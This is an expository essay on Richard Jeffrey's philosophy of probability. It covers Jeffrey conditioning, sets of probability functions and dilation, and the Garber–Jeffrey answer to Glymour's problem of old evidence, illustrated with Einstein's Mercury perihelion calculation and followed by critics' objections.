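# Richard Jeffrey's "Bayesianism with a Human Face": sets of probabilities and the problem of old evidence

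## What kind of Bayesian was Jeffrey, and why did he describe belief by sets of probabilities?

Bayesianism is the view that belief comes in degrees and that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the mathematics of probability. Philosophers of science use it to explain how evidence supports a theory, and decision theorists use it to explain how to choose under uncertainty. In its usual form, it requires a person to have an exact number for every proposition they might consider and to follow one fixed rule for changing those numbers when evidence comes in. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the Princeton philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that a Bayesian can do without both the exact numbers and the fixed rule.

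*Bayesianism with a human face* (1983) appeared in John Earman's edited volume *Testing Scientific Theories*, which citations date to 1983 or 1984. Jeffrey was answering the philosopher Clark Glymour, whose main objection to Bayesianism in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) was that it leaves no way for a fact already known to support a new theory. Cambridge University Press reprinted the essay in 1992 as the fifth chapter of Jeffrey's collection *Probability and the Art of Judgment*.

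A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A probability function assigns numbers to propositions according to the axioms of probability: no number is negative, a proposition true in every possible state of the world gets 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers. Credences are coherent when no set of bets made according to them loses money in every possible state of the world. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on each, and would lose 20 cents whether or not it rained. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that credences are coherent exactly when some probability function assigns the same numbers to those propositions.

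Under conditioning, the standard rule for learning, a person who learns E sets their new credence in a hypothesis H equal to their old p(H given E), which is p(H and E) divided by p(E). A logical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so on the standard reading a coherent person is certain of every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has yet proved. Philosophers call this awkward consequence of coherence logical omniscience.

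### Learning without a sentence to condition on

Glymour counted people as Bayesians only if they update by conditioning. Jeffrey replied that he was not a Bayesian in this sense, but that the word has another meaning with an equally good pedigree. In decision theory, "Bayes's rule" is the instruction to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald called such choices Bayes solutions in 1950. Wald was not a Bayesian, but he proved that these solutions form a complete class, which means roughly that a person who considers only them loses nothing by ignoring other options. Jeffrey's Bayesianism is of this decision-theoretic kind, which leaves open how credences should change.

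He leaves it open because it is unclear which proposition E a person should condition on. Any number of propositions may newly have probability 1 after an experience, and conditioning on different ones gives different results. Jeffrey argues that even the conjunction of all of them often leaves out too much of what the person learned, so conditioning on it doesn't always solve the problem. As he puts it, "the senses are not telegraph lines" that deliver finished sentences. He cites Frank Ramsey, who had made a similar complaint against John Maynard Keynes. Ramsey pointed out that a person may think they remember something without being sure, and that this seems to give some ground for believing it, though nothing has become certain.

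Jeffrey's main example comes from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a record of someone reading Shakespeare, and you are sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with a credence of about 0.5 in each. When the record starts, your credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused and justified this change, but you cannot describe them in a sentence that you now fully believe. If someone else wrote out that sentence, which would be immensely long, you would not recognise it.

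A defender of conditioning will want to say that such a sentence must exist, since there was definite evidence. Jeffrey grants the evidence but denies that anything follows about the listener. Few people could say what it was about the voice that they recognized, but they had good reason to be pretty sure it was Gielgud, and being unable to explain why doesn't make them irrational. He thinks most everyday recognition is like this, including recognizing friends' faces, handwriting and the taste of familiar food. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because a sentence that the listener could never have entertained had no prior probability for the listener, who therefore could not condition on it.

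What can the listener do instead? Write p for the old probability function and q for the new one, and take a partition, meaning a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. Here the list is O (Olivier) and G (Gielgud). Suppose that for every hypothesis H and every member E of the list

q(H given E) = p(H given E).

Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. The experience has changed how likely the members of the list are, but not what each of them would imply about anything else. Under rigidity the new credence in any H is

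q(H) = Σ q(E) p(H given E),

where the sum runs over the list. The proof takes two lines. Every coherent q satisfies q(H) = Σ q(E) q(H given E), and rigidity permits writing p for q in the last term. In the other direction, applying the formula to "H and E" makes every term but one vanish, which leaves q(H and E) = q(E) p(H given E), and that is rigidity again. Jeffrey called the rule probability kinematics; most writers now call it Jeffrey conditioning.

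In the essay, H is the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he was, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. H is likely if the reader was Olivier and unlikely if he was Gielgud, with illustrative conditional credences of 0.95 and 0.05. Before the record plays, the credence in H is 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The voice gave no direct evidence about Leigh, so rigidity holds. If the record had opened with a dedication to her, rigidity would have failed and the formula would have given the wrong answer.

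Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one member of the list, E, gets probability 1. It is therefore correct when the person now fully believes E and the probabilities of other propositions conditional on E have not changed. Each rule follows from the coherence of p and of q, taken separately, when its conditions hold, and nothing supports it when they fail. Jeffrey insists that neither rule has or needs any further justification. Several authors had shown that, among the functions that meet the conditions, both rules pick out the one closest to the old function on some measure of closeness. Jeffrey takes this result as support for the measures of closeness rather than for the rules.

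Jeffrey also points out that the result is modest in another way. When there are finitely many possibilities, the finest partition, which lists each one separately, always satisfies rigidity. But a person who has to supply a new credence for every possibility is starting over. The rule saves work only with a coarse partition like {O, G}, and then the person has to judge that rigidity holds for it. The 0.9 is also an input, since the theory doesn't determine whether the listener should have moved to 0.9 or to 0.7.

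### Why a set and not a single function

According to the second part of Glymour's definition, an ideally rational person has a probability for every sentence in a rich language. Jeffrey calls this "superhuman completeness" and rejects it because of his view of what credences are for. He follows Ramsey in measuring belief as a basis for action, which shows in preferences. If a person's preferences do not determine a single probability function, perhaps no other fact does.

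A small example in the essay shows how this works. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If the necessary proposition has desirability zero, then for any A, the desirability of A times p(A) plus the desirability of not-A times p(not-A) must equal zero, so the two desirabilities fix the odds on A. Suppose someone is indifferent between A and B, prefers both to the necessary proposition, prefers that to not-A and not-B, and is indifferent between those two. The odds on A and B must then be equal. The same person ranks C highest, followed by D, the necessary proposition, not-C and not-D. Since C is more desirable than D, and not-C is less undesirable than not-D, the odds on C must be lower than the odds on D.

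This person has never compared A with C, or considered "A and D". The preferences establish only that p(A) = p(B) and p(C) < p(D), and infinitely many probability functions satisfy those conditions. Jeffrey proposes that the whole set of these functions represents the person's state of belief. He calls such a set a probasition; other writers call it a credal set and speak of imprecise credence.

The name echoes "proposition". Philosophers often identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A possible world corresponds to a probability function that assigns 1 to whatever is true there and 0 to everything else. Without the restriction to 0 and 1, a set of possible worlds becomes a set of probability functions. A single complete function then has the role that a complete description of the world has in ordinary logic. Nobody's beliefs amount to a complete description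 of the world, and we don't consider them defective for that reason.

Gaps of this kind arise even when a person has some exact credences. Suppose p(A) = 0.3 and p(B) = 0.8. Jeffrey says that these values do not commit anyone to a definite credence in "A and B". The conjunction can be no more probable than A, so its maximum is 0.3. Only 0.2 of the probability lies outside B, so at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 of A must fall inside B. Any value from 0.1 to 0.3 is coherent. If the person then discovers that A and B are logically incompatible, the conjunction has probability 0, which is outside this range, so the person must give up at least one of the original credences. A logically omniscient person would never need to make such a discovery, but Jeffrey treats it as an ordinary part of reasoning.

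At the end of the essay, Jeffrey rejects the idea that one function in the set is your true state of belief and you just can't tell which. His argument is less a proof than a demonstration that one can reason perfectly well without such a function. Suppose you know that 7 of 10 past trials succeeded, but not which ones, and you regard those trials and the next one as equally likely to be successes. Your state is the set of all functions that give the eleven propositions the same probability. By a theorem that Jeffrey calls de Finetti's law of small numbers, the expected number of truths among some propositions equals the sum of their probabilities. Since you know that 7 of the past trials succeeded, 10 times the common probability is 7, and every function in the set gives the next trial a 0.7 probability of success. The functions still disagree about many other things, including whether the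 trials are independent, but you don't have to choose among them to reach this conclusion.

To condition a set R on E, we discard every function that gives E probability 0 and condition each of the others on E in the usual way. The results form the new set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a complete set of opinions and updates them alone. The person's belief is the state of the whole committee.

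### Sharp edges, and a quarrel with Levi

Jeffrey concedes a point made by the statistician I. J. Good, that a set has a definite boundary and beliefs do not. The set fully counts a function just inside its boundary and ignores one just outside. One remedy is to weight the functions, giving more weight to the more acceptable ones. But because the weights look like probabilities, they could be used to average the functions into a single one, which would make the imprecise state precise after all. According to Jeffrey, Good avoided this by using a set of weightings instead of a single weighting, then a set of weightings of those, and so on through higher and higher types.

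Jeffrey thinks the ascent to Good's higher types is unnecessary, because the averaging is a mistake. Suppose that under each function in the set, coin tosses are independent and have some fixed chance x of heads. Average these functions evenly over all x from 0 to 1. Under the average, the probability of heads is 1/2 on the first toss, but 2/3 on the second if the first came up heads. The tosses are no longer independent, so the average is not one of the functions the person found acceptable. De Finetti could average in this way because for him the functions represented other people's hypotheses about an objective chance. Here they are candidates for one's own credences, and an average of acceptable candidates may be unacceptable. On Jeffrey's reading, even weights mean only that the person would as soon act on one function as on another. He allows that higher types may sometimes be needed.

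The argument is good, but it may have the wrong target. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, reports that he could not find the objection to averaging anywhere in Good's papers, and he traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage. Good was willing to average but doubted that the higher-order probabilities would be precise.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia, had been representing belief by sets of probability functions since 1974. Jeffrey remarked in the essay that Levi's account looked the same as his own, except that Levi called it un-Bayesian. Levi objected strongly, and suspected Jeffrey of restating the orthodox Bayesian view in different terms. Levi called a credence imprecise when it has an exact value that nobody has measured, which any orthodox Bayesian can accept. He called it indeterminate when several probability functions are all permissible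 for use in decisions. He held that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate credences, because the evidence doesn't justify anything more definite.

Jeffrey had claimed that in his decision theory, which uses mathematics by Ethan Bolker, even a complete preference ranking normally fixes only a set of probability functions. Levi settled part of the dispute by showing, with an example, that such a set is not a state of belief in his own sense. Suppose three exclusive hypotheses have credences 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. "The first or the third" is then worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, less than the second hypothesis at 0.5. Credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 with utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0 produce the same ranking. But if the first credences are combined with the second utilities, "the first or the third" is worth 0.4 and the second hypothesis 0.3, so their order is reversed.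 Each credence function fits the ranking only when paired with its own utilities. If every credence function were permissible with any of the utilities, the person would not have a single ranking.

Jeffrey (1987) conceded this point in *Indefinite Probability Judgment*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes him as agreeing that this kind of indeterminacy, which coexists with fully determinate preferences, has nothing to do with Levi's questions. The concession doesn't affect the argument from fragmentary preferences, where the person has no complete ranking. Levi doubted that Jeffrey meant even this argument seriously, and guessed that he took the fragments to be partial views of a complete ranking. That guess is hard to believe, because *Bayesianism with a Human Face* closes by rejecting the blurred-photograph reading.

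Still, the two did not fully agree. By 1987 Jeffrey was saying that he used sets "peripherally and ad hoc", and that where he knew nothing he would often adopt a uniform distribution as an exact description of his uncertainty. He thought imprecision was allowed, while Levi thought it was sometimes required. So did James Joyce, whom Elga quotes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* as calling imprecise credences the proper response to unspecific evidence. Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, settled on the label "quasi-Bayesian" for those who accept indeterminate judgments.

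### Dilation

Jeffrey expected that conditioning would, in some cases, shrink a probasition. He measured its size by its diameter, the largest gap between the probabilities that any two functions in the set give to the same proposition. The best-known difficulty for imprecise credence is a case in which learning seems to enlarge the set.

Let X have probability 0.5. Let Y be independent of X, with a probability y about which you have no view at all, so that your set contains a function for every y from 0 to 1. You now learn that X and Y have the same truth value. The probability that both are true is y/2 and the probability that both are false is (1 − y)/2, so "same" had probability 1/2 whatever y is. The new credence in X is therefore

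p(X given same) = (y/2) / (1/2) = y.

Your credence in X was exactly 0.5 and now takes every value from 0 to 1. If you had learned that the truth values differ, it would have become 1 − y, which also covers the whole range. Losing a precise credence in this way, whichever answer you learn, is called dilation. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used it as an objection to sets of probabilities, with X as the proposition that a fair coin lands heads. He asked how news that links the coin to a statement you know nothing about can tell you anything about the coin.

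By Jeffrey's own measure, the set has not grown. Before the news, the functions for two values y and z differ most on Y, by the distance between y and z. After the news, their largest difference is that same distance, so the set's diameter is 1 both before and after. The functions already disagreed about Y, and the news extended that disagreement to X. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, show more generally that dilation is independent of whether the functions in a set move apart.

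The diameter can grow in other cases, however, so Jeffrey was wise to limit his expectation to "some cases". Suppose two probability functions both give E probability 0.01 and differ only inside E, where one gives all of that probability to H and the other gives none. Their largest difference is 0.01 before conditioning on E and 1 afterward.

Joyce's defence, discussed in Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, is that the news is relevant to X after all. If y is 0.9, learning "same" is strong evidence for X, and if y is 0.1, it is strong evidence against X. It is no evidence either way only if y is 0.5. So anyone who insists that the credence in X should stay at 0.5 is treating Y as if it had probability 0.5, which a person with no view about Y declined to assume. Pedersen and Wheeler add that dilation can occur only if the set contains probability functions on which the news and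 X are correlated. But they do not think we have to treat the coin as Joyce does, since other sets can represent the judgment that the news is irrelevant.

White also argued that, since you know in advance that your credence in X will spread over the whole range whichever answer you get, it seems you should spread it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two later states are different. After "same", each function in the set gives X the same probability as Y; after "different", each gives X the same probability as not-Y. The sets therefore differ even though the range of values for X is the same in both, which is a reason to follow Jeffrey in identifying belief with the set of functions rather than with a list of intervals.

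Joyce's defence seems to answer the charge of irrationality, but a problem remains. In 1967 Good proved that free information is worth having for someone with precise credences who maximises expected utility. Dilation undermines this result for imprecise credences, and attempts to restore it have so far succeeded only in part. How much that matters depends on how a person should choose when different options maximise expected utility under different functions in the set. In 1987 Jeffrey thought decision theory did not settle this.

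## How can a fact already known support a new theory?

On 18 November 1915, Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slowly over the centuries. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), but astronomers had measured about 45 more, give or take 5. The new theory accounted for 43, according to *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021). Although astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century, physicists found the argument very forceful.

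Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, a chapter of *Theory and Evidence*, used this case against the usual Bayesian account of evidence, on which E supports H when p(H given E) is greater than p(H). If E is already known, p(E) = 1. Then not-E has probability 0, so p(H and E) = p(H), and

p(H given E) = p(H and E) / p(E) = p(H).

On this account, Mercury gave Einstein's theory no support at all.

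One might reply that nobody is completely certain of a measurement, but this hardly helps. For any H and E,

p(H given E) − p(H) = p(not-E) × [p(H given E) − p(H given not-E)].

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so conditioning on E can't change the credence in H by more than the probability of not-E. If H implies E and p(E) = 0.99, a credence of 0.4 in H rises only to about 0.404.

Another reply is to use the credence you would have had in E if you hadn't known it. Glymour agrees that this works for coin tosses, where you can go back to your credences just before the toss. But there is no such moment for Mercury's anomaly, because confidence in it grew in stages. Leverrier computed the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890. Both men approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that it converged,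 so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. It was not until 1912 that Eric Doolittle reached nearly the same value as Newcomb by a method that avoided the assumption. It is hard to say which stage a physicist in 1915 should have gone back to.

### Garber's answer: the implication is the news

Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, published in the same volume as Jeffrey's essay, replies to Glymour. Garber finds two problems in the objection. The historical problem is to explain how thinking about a long-known fact could raise Einstein's confidence in his theory in 1915. The ahistorical problem is to explain why Mercury remains good evidence for relativity today, when physicists have long known both the theory and the fact and their confidence no longer changes. Garber assumes that some version of the "if you hadn't known it" reply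 will solve the ahistorical problem. He addresses the historical one, which that reply can't solve because Einstein's confidence really did rise.

Garber proposes that Einstein learned in November 1915 that his equations implied the anomaly, which Garber writes as H ⊢ E. The historical record supports this. Weinstein (2022) reports in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* that Einstein published new field equations on 4 November and was still extending them when he presented the Mercury result two weeks later. On 15 November he wrote to his friend Heinrich Zangger, "Imagine my good fortune!", and years later he said that the result had given him heart palpitations. He would hardly have reacted like that if he had already known that his equations implied the anomaly.

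Logical omniscience seems to leave a coherent person no room for doubt about H ⊢ E. Garber avoids this obstacle by changing what counts as a possible state of the world. He treats Bayesianism as a hand-held calculator, into which you enter only the sentences that matter for the problem, rather than as a design for a scientific robot with one language that can express everything.

For Mercury, the sentences are H, E and H ⊢ E. The calculator treats each as atomic, ignoring its internal structure, but you still use your knowledge of what the sentences mean when you choose your credences. A possible state of the world is now any way of making the three sentences true or false, which gives eight states. H ⊢ E is false in four of them, so you can bet against it without losing in every state, and coherence allows you any credence in it from 0 to 1. You still have to be certain of tautologies built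 from the three sentences, such as "H or not H".

Nothing so far makes "⊢" behave like implication. Garber therefore adds a condition that he calls (K*):

p(H and H ⊢ E) = p(H and E and H ⊢ E).

(K*) builds in modus ponens, the rule that takes you from H and "H implies E" to E, by giving probability 0 to any state in which H and H ⊢ E are true but E is false. Garber proves that a person can satisfy (K*) and still be uncertain about almost every implication in a much larger language. The condition is weak, though. Van Fraassen (1988) points out in *The problem of old evidence* that plain conjunction also obeys modus ponens. When p(E) = 1, (K*) holds automatically for that E, so it puts no limit on how learning H ⊢ E affects the probability of H.

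Garber gives a numerical example in which E is certain and both H and H ⊢ E have probability 0.4:

| | H ⊢ E true | H ⊢ E false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Conditioning on H ⊢ E raises the probability of H to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, almost double its earlier value, although E was certain throughout.

The result depends on the 0.3 in the top left corner, which Garber was free to choose. With the same totals, that number could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the new credence in H anything from 0 to 1. At 0.16, H and H ⊢ E would be independent, and the discovery would leave the credence in H unchanged. Garber proved more generally that for any credences in H and H ⊢ E strictly between 0 and 1, some probability functions make the discovery support H, provided E is neither contradictory nor logically tied to H in certain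 ways. The proof doesn't show that a reasonable person would have one of those functions.

Garber knew this, observing in note 28 that learning H ⊢ E raises the probability of H exactly when H ⊢ E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. In the table, those probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. But he admits he found it "impossible to specify in any illuminating way" when one should always expect such a difference. He says one wouldn't expect it if H were an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E were Kepler's laws.

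Glymour discussed an early version of this answer in his book. He thought it was correct in a sense, because what matters is discovering a structural connection between theory and evidence. But he doubted that the connection was simply implication, and he thought working out what it was would be far more interesting than tracking degrees of belief.

### Jeffrey's conditions

As Sprenger (2015) notes in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Garber proved that a solution exists, and Jeffrey supplied conditions under which learning H ⊢ E supports H. Jeffrey starts with Newton and the tides. He doubts that Newton knew the detailed facts when he formulated his theory of gravitation, for instance that the tide is greatest when the Sun and Moon line up with the Earth. But he supposes that Newton expected the theory to imply the truth about the tides, whatever that was, and knew whom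 to ask for the facts. Jeffrey presents this as a conjecture about Newton, and his theorems require only that someone could be in this position.

Take a question about the tides and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Jeffrey defines three propositions:

- S: H implies some answer on the list.
- T: H implies the true answer.
- F: H implies a false answer.

He treats F as the same proposition as "S and not T". This is right as long as H doesn't imply two incompatible answers. Sprenger's restatement lists that condition as a separate assumption. The proofs use "S and not T", so F means that here.

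David Lewis contributed the simplest case, in which you are certain of S but not of T. If H is true, it can't imply anything false, so p(T given H) = 1. Since p(T) is less than 1, H makes T more probable, and T therefore makes H more probable. John Etchemendy pointed out that this leaves out the case in which you are surprised that H implies anything about the tides. He replaced certainty of S with two weaker conditions, that you are not sure F is false and that you regard H and S as independent. Calvin Normore then saw that instead of independence, the proof needs only that learning S would not lower your credence in H.

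The result is Jeffrey's theorem III. In words, if you think H might imply a false answer, and learning that H implies some answer would not make you more doubtful of H, then learning that H implies the true answer supports H. In symbols:

if p(F) > 0 and p(H and S) ≥ p(H)p(S), then p(H and T) > p(H)p(T).

To prove it, suppose that H is true and implies some answer. By modus ponens that answer is true, so T holds. T always implies S, so "H and S" and "H and T" have the same probability; this is where (K*) comes in. Also, p(F) = p(S) − p(T), so if p(F) is positive, p(S) is greater than p(T). Therefore

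p(H and T) = p(H and S) ≥ p(H)p(S) > p(H)p(T).

The last step requires p(H) > 0, which Jeffrey doesn't state. If you have given H probability 0, no discovery of this kind can raise that probability. Otherwise, dividing by p(T) gives p(H given T) > p(H).

In a constructed example, let p(H) = 0.2, p(S) = 0.5 and p(T) = 0.3, with H independent of S. Then p(F) = 0.2, and p(H and S) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is also p(H and T). Learning T raises your credence in H to 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, while learning only S leaves it at 0.2. Learning F lowers it to 0, because a true theory has no false consequences.

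In this example, learning T multiplies your credence in H by p(S)/p(T), or 5/3. Your credence rises because you had thought H might give a wrong answer. It would rise more if you had thought a wrong answer more likely, and it would not change if you had been sure that any answer H gave would be right.

Theorem IV drops the condition on S and makes a weaker claim: you take H to be supported more strongly by its implying the truth about the tides than by its implying something about them. In symbols,

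if p(F) > 0, then p(H given T) > p(H given S).

This holds when the numerator is not 0, because the two fractions have the same numerator and the first has the smaller denominator. Jeffrey wanted this theorem because Garber's inequality leaves out whether E is true, and he wanted to show that believing E adds something to learning that H implies it.

### Two theories that gain nothing

A theory does not always gain support by implying a known truth. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. This would count against the theory, because the most likely explanation is that the theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory implies everything.

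Theorem III doesn't apply here, because learning S makes you more doubtful of H. If p(H and S) is 0.04 instead of 0.1, and the other credences from the constructed example stay the same, learning S lowers your credence in H from 0.2 to 0.08, and learning T lowers it to about 0.13. Theorem IV still holds, since 0.13 is more than 0.08, even though your credence in the theory falls in both cases. Theorem III's conclusion therefore depends mainly on the condition on S, as Sprenger also says of the corresponding condition in his restatement.

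The other case is a hypothesis built to imply the fact. If E is a known truth and G is an unrelated claim you would like to promote, you can let H be "E and G". You know from the start that H implies the true answer, so p(T) is already 1, p(F) is 0, and there is nothing to learn. Garber similarly says that when an author designs a theory to fit the evidence and knows it will fit, the author has already counted the evidence, whatever it is worth, in the theory's initial probability.

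Both accounts depend on what the theory's author knew, not what the author was aiming at. A physicist might write down equations hoping they give 43 seconds for Mercury, then need weeks of calculation to find out whether they do. Until the calculation is finished, F is still possible, and the theory can gain support from the result.

### From one particular fact to T

Theorem III is about learning T, but nobody learns T by itself. Newton learned that his theory implied a particular statement about the tides. Jeffrey connects the two with a short argument, which he credits to Lewis. If you are sure that E is about the tides, that H implies E, and that E is true, then you are sure of T. This is correct, but you can be sure of T without having learned only T. Jeffrey makes a similar point about S. Anyone who comes to believe T also comes to believe S, but conditioning on S would be wrong because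 it would leave out their having learned that the answer is true.

Conditioning on T is right if E was already certain, as it is in the case of old evidence. The true answer is then E with probability 1, so "H implies the true answer" and "H implies E" have the same truth value with probability 1, and conditioning on either gives the same result. The conditions of theorem III must then hold for the credences the person had just before the derivation, when E was already known.

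If E was not certain, the person learns both E and H ⊢ E, and conditioning on T is justified only if, given T, the probability of H does not depend on which answer is true. It can depend on this. In the constructed example, suppose there are two possible answers and T is equally likely to come true through either, with probability 0.15 each. Suppose also that the 0.1 probability of "H and T" divides into 0.09 with the first answer and 0.01 with the second. If you learn that the first answer is true and that H implies it, the probability of H rises to 0.09/0.15 = 0.6. If you learn the same about the second, it falls to 0.01/0.15, or about 0.07. T therefore supports H on average, but learning T through the second answer counts against H.

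Mercury is the easier kind of case because Einstein knew about the anomaly throughout. It also seems to fit Jeffrey's conditions better than his guess about Newton does. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory, so in 1915 Einstein could expect the new version to give some definite figure. He also knew the figure might be wrong, since the 1913 version had yielded only 18 seconds.

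That earlier failure is harder to fit into Jeffrey's account. Einstein had learned F about the 1913 theory, so the theory's probability should have dropped to 0. Instead he kept quiet about the 18 seconds and went on working on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational. Einstein and Besso had looked for other effects, including the Sun's rotation, that might account for the missing 25 seconds or so, but had found none. Weinstein thinks Einstein hoped that further terms in the calculation would correct the figure. In November 1915 he listed the 18 seconds for the first time among his reasons for giving up the theory.

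Jeffrey can allow for this because his H is a theory "together with auxiliary data". A false consequence refutes H as a whole, but the theory itself can survive if one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. When H succeeds, Theorem III shows that H as a whole becomes more probable, but not how much of the gain goes to the theory itself.

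## Did the Garber–Jeffrey answer survive criticism?

Garber and Jeffrey explained how Einstein's confidence could rise in 1915 although he had learned nothing new about Mercury. Most critics accept that discovering an implication can have this effect, but they doubt the conditions that Garber and Jeffrey impose. Several also think the answer leaves out the main question of how Mercury's orbit itself can be evidence.

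Glymour doubted more than the choice of implication as the connection between theory and fact. Sprenger quotes him as calling degree of belief "at best, epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product with no effect of its own. Sprenger replies that this is an objection to the whole Bayesian account of evidence, which has solved other puzzles, such as why varied evidence is worth more than repetitive evidence. Those successes are a reason to keep the account, but they don't resolve Glymour's objection in this case.

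Jeffrey's acupuncture example gives a better answer. Relativity and the acupuncture theory both imply a known truth, but only relativity gains support by doing so. Explaining the difference requires knowing what a person already believed about the two theories, which credences represent. Glymour could reply that relativity is connected to the fact by something richer than implication, and his book offers an account of such a connection, called bootstrap confirmation. But Garber allowed "⊢" to stand for that connection too.

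### The parts of the problem that the answer leaves alone

Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, divides Glymour's objection more finely than Garber did:

| Eells's name | What came first | When the question arises |
|---|---|---|
| Old new evidence | The theory | After the evidence is in |
| Old old evidence | The evidence | Some time after someone formulates the theory |
| New old evidence | The evidence | When someone formulates the theory |

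Garber and Jeffrey deal only with new old evidence. Within that category, Eells sets aside theories designed to explain the evidence. He thinks the evidence doesn't support those theories at all, though they may gain credibility because they are simple or because they would explain it.

For old new evidence, Eells treats confirmation as an event. Learning E raised the credence in H once and can't do so again, but E remains evidence for H because that increase took place. Whether E is evidence for H then depends on the order of discovery. Suppose the credence in H starts at 0.5 and would go to 0.7 on learning E alone, to 0.9 on learning a second piece of evidence F alone, and to 0.8 on learning both. Learning E first raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning E after F lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. Brian Skyrms suggested to Eells that we instead condition the starting function on all the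 evidence and compare the result with conditioning it on everything except E. Here that gives 0.8 against 0.9, so E counts against H whichever came first.

Eells extends the same treatment to old old evidence, so that whatever confirmed the theory at the start is still evidence for it now. But on Garber's account, it was the implication H ⊢ E that confirmed relativity. A physicist today could therefore count that implication as evidence for relativity, but still could not count the orbit of Mercury.

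### Objections to Garber's logic and Jeffrey's condition

Eells also thinks that Garber is lenient and strict in the wrong places. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology built from the sentences in the calculator, however long, but may doubt "everything that is F is F" if that is one of the atomic sentences. The reasoner may even be certain of "if A then B" because of its logical form and yet doubt H ⊢ E, although H and E have the same internal structure as A and B. Eells would rather excuse ignorance of a logical fact according to how complex the fact is, but he doesn't offer a measure of complexity.

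Ian Hacking had proposed a more lenient standard in 1967, on which a sentence counts as possible for you as long as you don't know it to be false. Eells objects that you would then be rational whenever you hadn't noticed your own incoherence. Garber's best defence is probably that his calculator handles only a few sentences. With three atomic sentences, you can check any tautology with an eight-row truth table, so requiring certainty about tautologies is not very demanding in the case he wants to explain.

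Van Fraassen argues that Garber's symbol "⊢" doesn't mean "implies". He thinks implication should obey not only modus ponens but also some form of conditional proof: if E is certain given H on every probability function in a suitable class, then H ⊢ E should be certain too. Suppose the class consists of the functions you could reach from your present one by learning. Learning never raises a probability of 0, so if E is already certain, it is certain on all of them, and H ⊢ E must have probability 1. Van Fraassen proves that H ⊢ E then always has the same probability as "not both H and not-E". To avoid this, he says, Garber would need to include functions on which E is not certain, and so would have to consider what people might have believed without the evidence.

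But the class of probability functions I could reach seems to be the wrong one for implication. Every function in it makes it certain that grass is green, but it doesn't follow that "snow is black" implies that grass is green. Implication concerns every logically possible case, including those that my knowledge rules out. If the class instead contains all probability functions, conditional proof forces certainty that H implies E only when the implication holds by propositional logic, and Garber can accept that for his atomic H and E.

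Jeffrey's theorem III assumes that learning S (that H implies some answer to the question) would not lower your credence in H. Eells finds this odd, because a theory that implies more has more ways to be wrong. He also shows that the assumption can fail for probable theories. Suppose you think H is as likely to imply a false answer as the true one. A true theory has no false consequences, so p(H given S) can be at most 1/2. If your credence in H was 0.6, learning S would lower it, so the theorem would not apply. Sprenger, following John Earman, adds that with these even odds, the assumption holds only if discovering that H implies the true answer would at least double your credence in H.

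This objection is weaker than it looks. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in H who thinks S is irrelevant to H must think that, given S, H has at least a 0.6 chance of implying the truth. A person who is confident in H but assigns even odds must therefore lose confidence in H on learning that it has any bearing on the matter, so even odds are not a neutral expression of ignorance.

Eells's other point is harder to answer. He imagines a pessimist who expects Einstein's equations to give a precise figure for Mercury and expects that figure to be wrong. Let T be the proposition that H implies the true answer, and let p(H) = 0.2, p(S) = 0.5, p(T) = 0.1 and p(H and T) = 0.08. Learning S lowers the credence in H to 0.16, so Jeffrey's condition fails, but learning T raises that credence to 0.8. Jeffrey's condition is therefore sufficient for support but not necessary, and it misses some of the most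 striking successes. Eells concludes that no single set of conditions will cover all cases, and that we should look at the background beliefs in each one.

### Was it Mercury or the implication?

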